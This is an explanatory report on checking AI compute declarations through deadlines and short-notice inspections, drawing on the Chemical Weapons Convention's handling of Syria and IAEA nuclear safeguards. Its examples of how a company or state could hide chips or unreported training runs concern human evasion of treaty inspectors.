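# Declaration Deadlines and Short-Notice Inspections for Verifying AI Compute Reports

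## What declarations and inspections each establish

In arms control, verification is how the parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. Several regimes do this in two steps. Each state submits, by a fixed date, a declaration, which is a formal statement of what it holds or does. Inspectors then compare the declaration with what they find on site. A short-notice inspection is one announced only hours or a few days before the inspectors gain access, and the time between the announcement and their access is the notice period. States have applied versions of this sequence to chemical weapons, nuclear material and missiles.

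A small body of research examines whether the same sequence of declaration and inspection could check reports about artificial intelligence (AI). A company or state would declare its compute, which means either the computing capacity available to it or the amount of computation it has used. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of the proposed measures, covers eight proposals for international AI agreements that specify enforcement or verification in substantial detail. One source lists up to a hundred separate policies.

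### Why the declaration comes first

It is usually easy to show that something exists but hard to show that nothing else does. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the example of a government that can credibly account for what a known research team is doing but can hardly demonstrate that no other team is doing forbidden work elsewhere. Inspectors face the same problem if they enter a country without a declared list. They have no obvious place to begin, and nothing they find would contradict what the government has told them.

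Harack and colleagues point out that verification tends to start from declared objects, sites, activities and people, because a declaration contains a limited number of concrete claims. If a company reports 8,000 chips at a named address, inspectors can disprove the claim by counting them. Once the declaration deadline passes, omitting a site is itself a breach, and inspectors who find the site need not prove what its owner meant to do there. Before the deadline, a site may be missing only because the paperwork is unfinished.

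The duty to declare also helps to assign blame. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that a cloud company or host government can reasonably expect to notice a violation on its own hardware or territory before an international inspectorate would. If it had a duty to report the violation and did not, it could be complicit. They also suggest presuming a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as is already done in nuclear non-proliferation.

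How often declarations should be due depends partly on cost. Baker and colleagues estimate that making most checks ten times more timely costs about ten times as much. Past some point, faster checks help little, because requests for clarification and political deliberation may take days anyway.

### Correctness and completeness

A declaration can fail on correctness, by misstating what it covers, or on completeness, by leaving out something its author had to declare. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, regularly uses this distinction.

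Visits to declared sites test only whether a declaration is correct. Even if inspectors visit every site on the list and find each entry accurate, they learn nothing about sites missing from it. The IAEA worked under this limitation for about two decades. Richard Hooper, who managed the programme that reformed the system, wrote in an article for the IAEA (2003) that inspectors used to verify the correctness of a state's initial report and then proceed location by location, on the unstated assumption that the report was complete. The discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq in the early 1990s discredited that assumption.

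Findings of correctness and completeness rest on different evidence. For correctness, the IAEA checks that stocks and flows of material match the records, that a plant's design and operation match their description, and that the operator's measuring systems meet international standards. Completeness requires evidence about the whole country. Analysts ask whether production and imports fit the declared use of material, whether research fits the declared plans, and how the state could plausibly acquire material for a weapon. They also compare the declaration with outside information. According to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*, this includes government documents, operators' publications and scientific literature, along with a very small share that states or organisations volunteer.

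Inspections can also help to check whether a declaration is complete. Hooper listed short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site among the measures that help to detect undeclared activity, which may be a few hundred metres from declared material. But he warned that establishing completeness may require access to people and places that the state has no legal duty to provide. A finding of completeness is therefore a judgement that many pieces of information are consistent, and it depends heavily on how much the state cooperates.

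### Compute as something to count

The main inputs to an AI model are data, algorithms and compute. Compute comes from AI chips, which are processors designed for training or running AI models. Developers link thousands of these chips into a cluster, and a data centre is a building that holds one or more clusters. Training initially creates a model, fine-tuning shapes its behaviour afterwards, and inference is the use of the finished model to do work. A training run is any computation that sets or adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the term includes fine-tuning.

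Researchers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetic steps it takes. The total is a product:

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds × share of peak speed achieved

NVIDIA's H100 AI chip performs about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second at its peak. A developer that runs 5,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent of that speed uses about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Analysts often convert other hardware into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. A hundred high-end gaming cards make 33 H100-equivalents, according to Baker and colleagues' figures.

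Verification researchers are interested in compute because it is bulky and specialised. Training data and algorithms take up little space and are easy to copy. Electricity for data centres needs large infrastructure, but electricity has many other uses, so tracking it would mean monitoring much unrelated activity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that outsiders can measure compute, that its owner can physically restrict access to it, and that its supply is concentrated, with TSMC manufacturing roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

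This argument is strongest for large holdings. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly because a rule on tens of chips would require inspectors to check that nobody had secretly assembled a hundred gaming cards. Even large projects may be less conspicuous than they sound. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers can spread the training of one model over several data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, the size of any one building is a poor guide to the size of the project. Better chips and algorithms also reduce the hardware a violator needs, and Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could hold a fixed limit on compute or capabilities indefinitely. Finding a data centre also reveals little about what its chips are computing.

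### Three kinds of compute report

An inventory lists AI chips and their locations on a given date. Inspectors can check it by visiting those locations and counting the chips. An inventory is also the least sensitive report to hand over. Baker and colleagues think it would be of little direct use to a competitor, and they note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Harack and colleagues see a bigger obstacle, because an army that regards its chips as crucial to its strength will not want a rival to know where they all are.

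An account of use describes what the chips did over a period, such as a quarter. In the scheme Baker and colleagues propose, it would include model weights (the parameters set by training), training and usage data, and code. Because these are a developer's most valuable secrets, protected computers would run the checks and release little more than the result.

An account of use can be incomplete because the owner hid a whole cluster, as with an inventory, or because it declared the cluster but left out some of the work done there. Any surviving evidence of that omitted work would be inside a declared data centre. Visits to declared sites therefore test only the correctness of an inventory, but they may also uncover omissions from an account of use.

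A developer files a notice for a single training run before the run begins. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would notify their host government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the compute would verify the notice before granting access, and the rule would at first cover only large runs. A developer that owns its chips would not face the supplier's check. There is also nothing to inspect when a notice arrives, because its accuracy depends on what the developer does later, and a missing notice can be detected only through signs of the run itself. The board adds that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

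An agreement's rule determines which reports it needs. To enforce a cap on the compute each party owns, Baker and colleagues would ask only for inventories and a search for hidden clusters. To check that a company runs the model it claims to run, an agreement needs accurate reports of use, but they hardly need to be complete. A ban on some kind of training is much harder to verify, because the banned run could happen in any cluster, declared or not. A violator needs to exploit only one gap, so the paper puts a regime's overall chance of detection at roughly that of its weakest check.

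An inventory of chips and an account of their use together limit how much compute a developer could hide. Compute is finite, so, as Harack and colleagues point out, the more of it verified activities account for, the less remains for hidden ones. The 5,000 chips in the calculation above supply 10.8 million chip-hours in 90 days. If verified work uses 10 million of them, at most 800,000 remain for anything else. This limit holds only if the figures are accurate. A developer could claim that a run reached 20 per cent of peak speed when it reached 40, report twice the hours that the run took, and use the extra hours for something else. Technical checks on chip use are meant to prevent this. The limit also doesn't cover chips missing from the inventory.

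### Notice period and removal time

An inspection can expose a false report only if evidence that the report is false survives the notice period, the inspectors are allowed to look where that evidence is, and they can recognise it. These conditions apply to missiles, drums of chemicals and computer files, but the results are very different for each.

Suppose a company declares 8,000 AI chips at a data centre, keeps 10,000 there, and has used them for a training run that it did not report. The chips sit in servers of eight, so the surplus fills 250 servers, which the company's crew can remove in five days at 50 a day. If inspectors give 24 hours' notice, 200 surplus servers are still in place when they arrive, and they can prove the inventory false by counting the chips. If they give a week's notice, they find exactly 8,000 chips. No practicable notice period is short enough to protect the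 file that logs the training run, because somebody can delete it in seconds while the inspectors are showing their papers at the gate.

Even if the evidence survives until inspectors arrive, they may not be able to reach it or recognize it. If they are allowed to enter only the hall that the company named, and the surplus chips are in the next one, they will count 8,000 chips however quickly they come. Almost anyone can count servers against a list, but a row of servers looks much the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

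A violator may also have more time than the formal notice period, because a company that can predict the visit, from a regular schedule or a leak, can start clearing out earlier. But removing servers can leave evidence, since trucks are visible from outside and the servers have to go somewhere. An unreported run also leaves traces beyond its log, including the model it produced and the memories of the people who worked on it. Those memories outlast any notice period, but they help only if inspectors may question the staff and someone is willing to talk. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective such interviews are, because that depends on how well accomplices can lie.

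Frequent visits and sudden visits solve different problems. To detect a diversion before it could lead to a bomb, the IAEA traditionally based the frequency of its checks on conversion time, its estimate of how long a state would need to turn a given material into a form usable in weapons. Notice periods affect what is still at the site when inspectors arrive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic or surprise inspections of data centres as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor continuously. The lack of continuous monitoring matters little for checking an inventory, which describes a site on one date, but it matters a great deal for checking an account of three months' use, because a visit shows only a day or two of that period.

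An agreement can avoid the deletion problem by having the trace recorded in advance, out of the operator's reach. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes capturing all traffic between a data centre and the outside world and storing a timestamped hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator would later have to show that its declared workloads match the recorded traffic. Deleting a file would not help the operator, because it could then no longer show the match. The method works only where the verifier has equipment on the data centre's connection, and the paper does not cover undeclared compute.

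## The Chemical Weapons Convention and Syria's declaration

Since 1997, the Chemical Weapons Convention has banned chemical weapons and required its members to declare what they hold and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague. The treaty sets a time limit for nearly every step, so one can calculate how much time a violator would have for removing evidence. Syria tested the treaty severely when it filed a false declaration in 2013, and part of its arsenal stayed hidden until 2026.

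### Declarations and routine inspections

The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* gives a new member 30 days to file its first declaration. The member must report the precise location and total quantity of its chemical weapons, with a detailed inventory. It must also list every plant that has made such weapons since 1 January 1946, and any laboratory or test site built mainly to develop them. A state that has none of these must declare that too.

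After filing its declaration, a state must immediately show inspectors the declared weapons, and it may move them only to a place of destruction. If it discovers more weapons later, it must report, secure and destroy them. Honest governments need this rule because old shells turn up in forgotten depots, but a government that has hidden a weapon can also use the rule to claim it has just found the weapon when inspectors are close to proving it exists.

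The treaty counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and quantity consistent with that use. Chlorine, for example, is legal for treating water but not for filling bombs. Inspectors cannot observe intentions, so the negotiators regulated civilian industry through lists of chemicals, called schedules, and quantity thresholds. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents such as sarin, which have almost no civilian use. Schedule 2 consists mostly of chemicals used to make those agents, and Schedule 3 of chemicals that industry produces in bulk. The treaty also covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals.

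States report on their chemical industry every year. For chemicals on Schedules 1 to 3, they declare the past year's activities within 90 days of the year's end and also forecast the next year's. The forecast for Schedules 2 and 3 is due 60 days before the year begins, and states must declare any activity they add later at least five days before it starts.

The notice required for routine inspections depends on the class of site. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, contains the rules for weapons sites.

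| Declared site | What a state must declare | Minimum notice | Longest inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons sites and Schedule 1 facilities | All, except laboratories making under 100 g a year | 24 hours before inspectors enter the country (72 for a first inspection) | Varies by facility |
| Schedule 2 plants | More than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours before they reach the plant | 96 hours |
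| Schedule 3 plants | More than 30 tonnes a year | 120 hours before they reach the plant | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemical plants | More than 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 120 hours before they reach the plant | 24 hours |

At a weapons site, the host has up to 12 hours to bring the team from the border, so the time between notice and arrival can be 36 hours. Notice is longer for less dangerous chemicals. With five days' notice, the operator of a civilian plant could move some drums, but would have much more trouble rebuilding the reaction vessels, pipework and waste-treatment equipment that inspectors examine. Inspectors may also take samples.

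Routine inspections of ordinary industry are also rare. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants together, the number of visits a country receives in a year cannot exceed three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites gets at most eight visits a year, so the average wait for each site is at least 12.5 years. With 1,000 sites, it is at least 50 years. The OPCW chooses sites at random, weighted by factors such as geography and the chemicals involved, so an operator cannot tell when it will be inspected, though it may reasonably expect to go a decade without an inspection.

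Declarations can expose errors even without an inspection. Tanzman and Kellman (2000), in *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, note that each state must break down its Schedule 3 imports and exports by country. The OPCW can then compare the exporting state's figures with the importing state's. This works only if most states file accurately and on time. If many are careless, they warn, a serious violation could go unnoticed among ordinary mistakes.

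### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Routine inspections cover only the sites a state has declared. A member that suspects another member of a violation can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any place in the other member's territory, declared or not. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has borrowed challenge inspections for a draft AI agreement.

The requesting state sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and to the Executive Council of 41 member governments. The request must name the country and the point of entry, describe the size and type of the site, and give the grounds for suspicion. The requesting state can withhold the exact location until the OPCW has to pass it on, which limits the damage if a Council member leaks the request.

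The inspection then proceeds unless the Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The Council may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Blocking an inspection requires three-quarters of all 41 members, or 31 votes, so the inspection goes ahead if at least eleven members oppose the block or abstain. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision, and the Council's discussions may not delay the inspectors.

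Part X of the Verification Annex sets the timetable from there. The hours below are for a case in which the OPCW gives the minimum notice and the accused state takes all the time it is allowed at an undeclared site.

| Hours after notice | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The OPCW gives the state the request and the location |
| 12 | Inspectors arrive at the point of entry |
| 24 | The state must start recording vehicles that leave the site |
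| 36 | The state must have accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
| 48 | The state must have brought the inspectors to the perimeter, where they begin watching the exits |
| 120 | The state must let them in |
| 204 | The inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it |

Much of this time goes to arguing over the site's perimeter. The requester draws one at least ten metres outside any building. If the state objects, it may propose another, but this must include the whole of the requested area, so the state can keep inspectors farther back but cannot exclude a building. The two sides may argue for 24 hours at the point of entry and for another 72 once the inspectors have reached the site. If they still disagree, the state's perimeter becomes final, but the state must still give access within the area originally requested.

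The longest lawful delay between notice and access is therefore 120 hours, at an undeclared site. At a declared weapons site or plant, the limit is 39 hours: 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, 24 hours to bring it to the perimeter, and up to three hours for the briefing. The treaty gives the most time at undeclared sites, where a violator is most likely to keep what it is hiding. The delay protects states with legitimate secrets, which may need days to work out what they can show inspectors.

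How much a violator could remove depends on which part of the five days it uses. For the first 24 hours, nobody has to record what leaves. For up to 24 more hours, the accused state may do the recording itself, using traffic logs, photographs or video. During the last 72 hours, the inspectors stand outside, photograph the traffic and may check vehicles leaving the site, though the state can limit what they see inside the vehicles.

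A few dozen aerial bombs would probably fit on a handful of trucks and could be removed within the first day, but a large stockpile would take much longer. Syria's declared stock of about 1,300 tonnes took nearly six months to ship abroad in 2014, although war slowed the work. A production line is even harder to move, and it is often easy to recognise because toxic and corrosive chemicals require special alloys, containment and air filters. Even if a violator emptied the building, chemicals could remain in the floor. Inspectors may also take wipe, air, soil and effluent samples from a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter, starting as soon as they arrive.

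Inspectors may not search people or private cars leaving the site, so an employee could carry out small objects such as papers, a hard drive or a few vials at any time during the five days. The procedure is reasonably good at preserving heavy equipment and contamination, but it does very little to preserve records.

### Managed access

Rules known as managed access let the inspected state shield secrets from inspectors while they check compliance. The state may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, and log off computers. It may restrict laboratory analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals and their breakdown products. In exceptional cases, it may admit only one inspector to part of a site.

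The inspected state may also ask the inspectors to choose a number of buildings rather than enter all of them. Suppose a base has 40 identical bunkers and the inspectors may choose ten. If the state has hidden shells in one bunker, the inspectors have a 25 per cent chance of picking it. If it has spread them over four, the chance of picking at least one of the four rises to about 70 per cent. The method works best against a violator with a lot to hide, provided the inspectors choose after it is too late to move anything.

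In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has shielded is unrelated to the accusation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may shield things to protect national security, but not to conceal a breach. The inspectors cannot force entry, but they can describe in their final report how much access and cooperation they received, and the Council can draw its own conclusions.

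These rules suit chemical weapons because the evidence is usually a substance or a machine, and switching off the screens in a building does not affect a soil sample. In a data centre, logging off the computers could hide what the inspectors had come to check.

British officials tested challenge inspections at their own military sites in the late 1980s and early 1990s, while negotiators were still working on the treaty. They found that staff could protect most unrelated secrets if they had prepared beforehand and could negotiate access place by place. The OPCW has run exercises since. Such trials are useful evidence that a government can admit inspectors without giving away its other secrets. They provide much less evidence about whether inspectors would catch a cheating government, since the hosts had volunteered and had no illegal weapons to hide.

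### Why no state has requested one

By the treaty's fifth review conference in 2023, 26 years after it took effect, no state had requested a challenge inspection. The inspections in Syria described below were not challenge inspections.

Supporters of the procedure can argue that the threat of an inspection anywhere has been enough to make governments comply, and this may be true of some countries. But Syria kept undeclared weapons after accepting the same obligation in 2013.

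A second explanation is that making a request is risky for the accuser. It has to give its reasons, which may reveal how its intelligence services learned of the site. If the inspectors find nothing, the Council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and if so, it may consider charging the accuser for part of the inspection. The accused may also retaliate with a request of its own. The five-day delay adds to these risks, because inspectors could find a clean site even when the suspicion was correct. The longer the procedure goes unused, the more a first request would look like a major diplomatic attack.

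A third explanation is that governments have had less confrontational options. A state can ask another for clarification and must receive an answer within ten days, and private consultations can continue for years without a formal accusation. Fear that the Council would block a request explains very little, because blocking one takes 31 votes and Syria's supporters could not have come close to that number on their own.

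Tanzman and Kellman expected accurate declarations to help a state avoid a challenge inspection, while gaps or inconsistencies might provoke one. Inconsistencies in Syria's declaration accumulated for more than ten years, yet no state requested a challenge inspection. The drawbacks of requesting one and the availability of alternatives could both explain this, but it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

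### Syria's deadlines of 2013

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013 to ward off air strikes after a chemical attack on the outskirts of Damascus, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The attack, in the Ghouta suburbs, killed more than 1,400 civilians, according to Al-jnaidi's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تعيد لسوريا كامل حقوقها وامتيازاتها* (2026).

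On 27 September the Executive Council gave Syria a much tighter timetable than the treaty's own. Syria had sent a first list of its holdings on 19 September. It had a week to add details and 30 days to file its full declaration, which would otherwise have been due in mid-November. It had to destroy its production and filling equipment by 1 November and get rid of everything else by the middle of 2014, whereas the treaty had given its original members ten years. Inspectors were to start work in Syria by 1 October.

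The decision also let inspectors visit any site that Syria had not declared but a member state identified as part of the programme, unless the director-general thought the visit unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. This offered much of what a challenge inspection offers, without the negotiation over perimeters under Part X, which helps to explain why no member state used the formal procedure against Syria.

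The inspectors worked quickly, and by the end of October they had visited 21 of the 23 sites declared at that point. Fighting kept them from the other two. Syria put its declared production equipment out of use by the deadline. The last of the declared chemicals left the country in June 2014, during the civil war and a few months after the first shipment.

This was a considerable success as a test of whether the declaration was correct, and the short deadlines left little time for the declared items to disappear. It did not show whether the declaration was complete.

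### Samples, amendments and continued use

In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to examine the gaps in Syria's declaration. Over the following years Syria amended it more than a dozen times, and the number of declared sites eventually reached 26. Iraq had also revised its chemical declarations repeatedly in the 1990s. An amendment can be an honest correction, or it can concede only what inspectors already know. The wording may be identical in both cases, so a longer version is not necessarily more complete.

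Samples contradicted Syria's account several times. Inspectors found precursors of the nerve agents sarin and VX in samples they took at a military research centre in late 2014 and early 2015, and Syria had not accounted for the precursors' presence there. In September 2020, samples from large storage containers at a declared site contained a pure chemical warfare agent that did not match what Syria had declared. The OPCW's team also concluded that Syria had made or weaponised nerve agents at a plant that the government said had never been used for that purpose.

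All three discoveries concerned places that Syria had declared, or at least places that inspectors could enter. The samples showed that Syria had omitted activities from its declaration, because residues remained long after the work stopped. Inspectors could not use a soil sample from one site to work out where Syria had put a bomb at another.

The clearest sign that Syria still had chemical weapons was that its forces kept using them. As Al-jnaidi notes, the destruction completed in 2014 had covered only the sites that the government reported, and its forces later carried out chlorine and sarin attacks in several cities. The OPCW established that they had used chemical weapons at Latamneh in March 2017 and at Saraqib in February 2018. The use of chlorine proves little about a hidden stockpile because any country can buy it, but a state that has given up its nerve agents has no sarin to use.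 The use of sarin in 2017 therefore meant that Syria had either kept some back or made more. Inspectors got this evidence only after people had been killed, so it is a terrible substitute for a complete declaration.

Physical evidence could also disappear after inspectors had seen it. In 2021 Syria told the OPCW that an air strike had destroyed two cylinders connected with a 2018 attack on the town of Douma. Inspectors had examined the cylinders at a different site and told Syria not to move them. A short notice period does not protect evidence that inspectors have already examined and left with its owner.

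In April 2021 the treaty's members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, which they had never done to any state before. Syria still did not produce a complete declaration. By late 2024 the OPCW had opened 26 formal questions about the declaration and closed seven. Since 2014 it had been unable to confirm that the declaration was accurate and complete. According to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026), OPCW experts were concerned about large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that nobody had verified.

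### What inspectors have found since December 2024

Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024. The new authorities promised to destroy whatever remained of its chemical weapons and, unlike Assad, wanted inspectors to find them.

The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*, an account of a Security Council briefing in January 2026, reports that information given to the OPCW suggested that more than 100 sites beyond the 26 Syria had declared might have been involved in its chemical weapons programme. Syria's delegate said that eight OPCW deployments had visited 23 sites with unrestricted access. Based on the 2025 visits, the OPCW thought that at least two locations might have belonged in the declaration. Even with full cooperation, visiting 100 sites at the same rate of about 23 a year would take more than four years, and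 some are in dangerous areas.

At that stage much of the investigation took place away from the suspected sites. In March 2026 the UN's disarmament office told the Security Council that conflict in the region had put further visits on hold, but that OPCW staff were still interviewing people and reviewing documents (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). That month the OPCW (2026) described a reassessment of the entire programme, with a full inventory of sites, equipment and munitions. It was using sample results and interviews with former chemical weapons experts to work out what had happened at places its teams had already visited. While the old government held power, those experts would have had to speak against their own employer.

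Visits resumed in May, and the inspectors reached several undeclared locations they had marked as high priority. According to Associated Press, the OPCW's 24 May monthly report to its Council, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), disclosed dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets at several of these locations. Deutschlandfunk's *Syrien* (2026) placed the finds around Hama, Homs and Latakia, areas considered strongholds of the old government during the war.

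Syria published its own count of 54 aerial bombs similar to those used at Latamneh in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those fired at Ghouta in 2013, according to Karabacak and Demir (2026) in *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found*. The finds also included ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing and storing chemicals. Syrian specialists found the items during searches and investigations, and OPCW inspectors then verified them. The authorities had detained 18 people, including senior officers, former experts from the state research centre and members of the programme's security unit.

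Syria's new government gave the OPCW 34 sealed boxes of documents to analyse, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*. Neither Syria nor the OPCW appears to have said which document or witness led to which munition, so their contributions cannot be ranked, but the timing suggests that the new government's cooperation mattered. Inspectors had spent ten years sampling and questioning under the hostile former government without finding these weapons. The discoveries came about 17 months after that government fell, once the new authorities could open military sites, hand over files and arrest the people who had run the programme, none of which international inspectors can do themselves.

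The OPCW's Council responded in July by restoring Syria's voting rights and approving plans to destroy some of the newly declared stock at Al Qutayfah, north of Damascus, including materials for making a nerve agent, as Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first declared chemical weapons whose destruction in Syria they had confirmed since 2014, according to a statement by the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, in Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

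Dallafior was speaking in November 2026 at the annual conference of the treaty's members. Syria's minister for emergencies said there that his government had handed over more than 100,000 pages, arranged interviews with witnesses, and opened places that inspectors had previously been unable to enter. Earlier that month, an OPCW team had identified what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

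## Nuclear safeguards and North Korea's declaration

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on its civilian nuclear material. Safeguards begin with a declaration due by a fixed date, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they then track the weight of that material from one report to the next. North Korea filed its first declaration early in 1992, and within months inspectors had shown from traces of plutonium that it was false. North Korea then refused them access to the places where they hoped to find out how inaccurate the declaration was.

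### Accounting for material

Most states' obligations follow a model text from 1972, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements* (INFCIRC/153). A state must send an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect. If the agreement takes effect on 10 April, the report is due by 30 May and must describe stocks as they stood on 30 April.

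After that, the state keeps separate books for each plant or part of a plant. It reports receipts, shipments and other changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur. From time to time the operator also measures everything it holds, and the state has 30 days to report the result. The IAEA can then draw up a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

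Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg, ships 850 kg and measures 245 kg at the end, leaving 5 kg unaccounted for. This doesn't mean that anyone took it, because powders and liquids stick to equipment and no instrument is perfect. An error of 0.5 per cent in measuring the 900 kg received would explain 4.5 kg of the gap. At a plant ten times as large, the same error would be 45 kg, more than five times what the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. Material accountancy is therefore weakest at the largest plants, and the IAEA has to state the limits of accuracy with every balance.

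The reports are also slow. If a plant ships plutonium on 1 March, the state can lawfully wait until 30 April to report the change. It must report a suspected loss above an agreed limit without delay, but it is unlikely to do so if it is diverting the plutonium itself. Inspectors can audit the monthly reports, and operators must keep the underlying records for at least five years, but the reports are of little use for detecting a diversion quickly.

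### How often inspectors come

Inspection frequency depends on how much nuclear material a plant has and how quickly a state could make a bomb from it. In its glossary of safeguards terms, the IAEA (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. The IAEA estimates conversion time as the time needed to turn the material into finished metal bomb parts, excluding transport and final assembly. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything it needs.

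| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| The same, in irradiated reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

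Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, and uranium with 20 per cent or more counts as highly enriched.

The IAEA derived its timeliness goals, the periods within which it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity, from these conversion times. The traditional goals are one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's guideline that detection time should roughly match conversion time. A monthly check does not meet that guideline for metal, because a state that had prepared everything could take plutonium the day after an inspection and have finished parts about three weeks before the next one.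 The guideline allows longer detection times in countries where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity. Since the early 2000s, the agency has increasingly tailored its inspections to each country.

INFCIRC/153 also limits how much inspection a state must accept. It measures material in effective kilograms. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, while a kilogram of low-enriched uranium counts as much less. A plant with no more than five effective kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year. For larger plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the yearly maximum is 30 × √E person-days, where E is the stock or annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. This maximum is never less than 450 person-days. Quadrupling a plant's material from 400 to 1,600 effective kilograms only doubles the maximum,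 from 600 to 1,200 person-days.

For routine inspections, the IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice at the more sensitive plants and a week's notice at most others. It may make some inspections without notice. But the agreement requires it, where practicable, to tell the state the general periods in which to expect inspections, including unannounced ones, which makes them less of a surprise.

A week is long enough for an operator to borrow material from another plant and put it where the missing material should be. The IAEA lists such borrowing among the known methods of concealment, along with dummy fuel assemblies. To counter borrowing, it inspects several plants at once, or within a short period, so that an operator cannot present the same uranium twice.

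### The Additional Protocol

All these checks begin with material the state has declared. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997, which states can accept in addition to their existing agreements. It requires a much wider declaration within 180 days of taking effect, with updates by 15 May each year. A state must describe its uranium mines, every building on its nuclear sites, fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, factories that make equipment such as centrifuge parts, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years.

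Much of this information doesn't involve amounts of material that inspectors can add up and check. They use it to look for contradictions, such as a country that makes centrifuge rotors but declares no enrichment research. The longer deadline is understandable because a government may have to ask dozens of companies and universities what they do, but it also gives a dishonest government six months to empty a laboratory.

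The protocol gives inspectors a right to "complementary access" if they give at least 24 hours' written notice with reasons. If they are already inspecting a nuclear site and want to see another building there, they need to give only two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains that the 24-hour rule extends to any location the IAEA specifies, including places the state has not declared. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state accused over an undeclared site can lawfully take 120 hours to let inspectors in.

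The difference is smaller in practice than those figures suggest. When the IAEA finds an inconsistency, it normally has to let the state explain before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The state can also ask for managed access, and if it cannot open an undeclared location, it must try to satisfy the IAEA another way, such as by giving access to a neighboring location. The IAEA also may not use complementary access to check the wider declaration systematically. It has to choose locations selectively or have a question to resolve.

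Two-hour access already had a precedent at enrichment plants. In 1983, the countries with centrifuge technology agreed to admit inspectors to the centrifuge halls within two hours (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006, *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*). Operators can use that time to protect commercial secrets. They would probably need much longer to remove signs of having made highly enriched uranium, because they would have to reconnect the pipework between machines and clean away particles of the product.

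### Declarations fixed before an inspection

At plants that make reactor fuel, the IAEA had trouble checking material that arrived and left between visits. Cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in uranium enrichment, arrive throughout the year, and finished fuel assemblies leave. An inspector who comes on a date known in advance sees only what is there that day, so the operator can misreport the rest with little risk.

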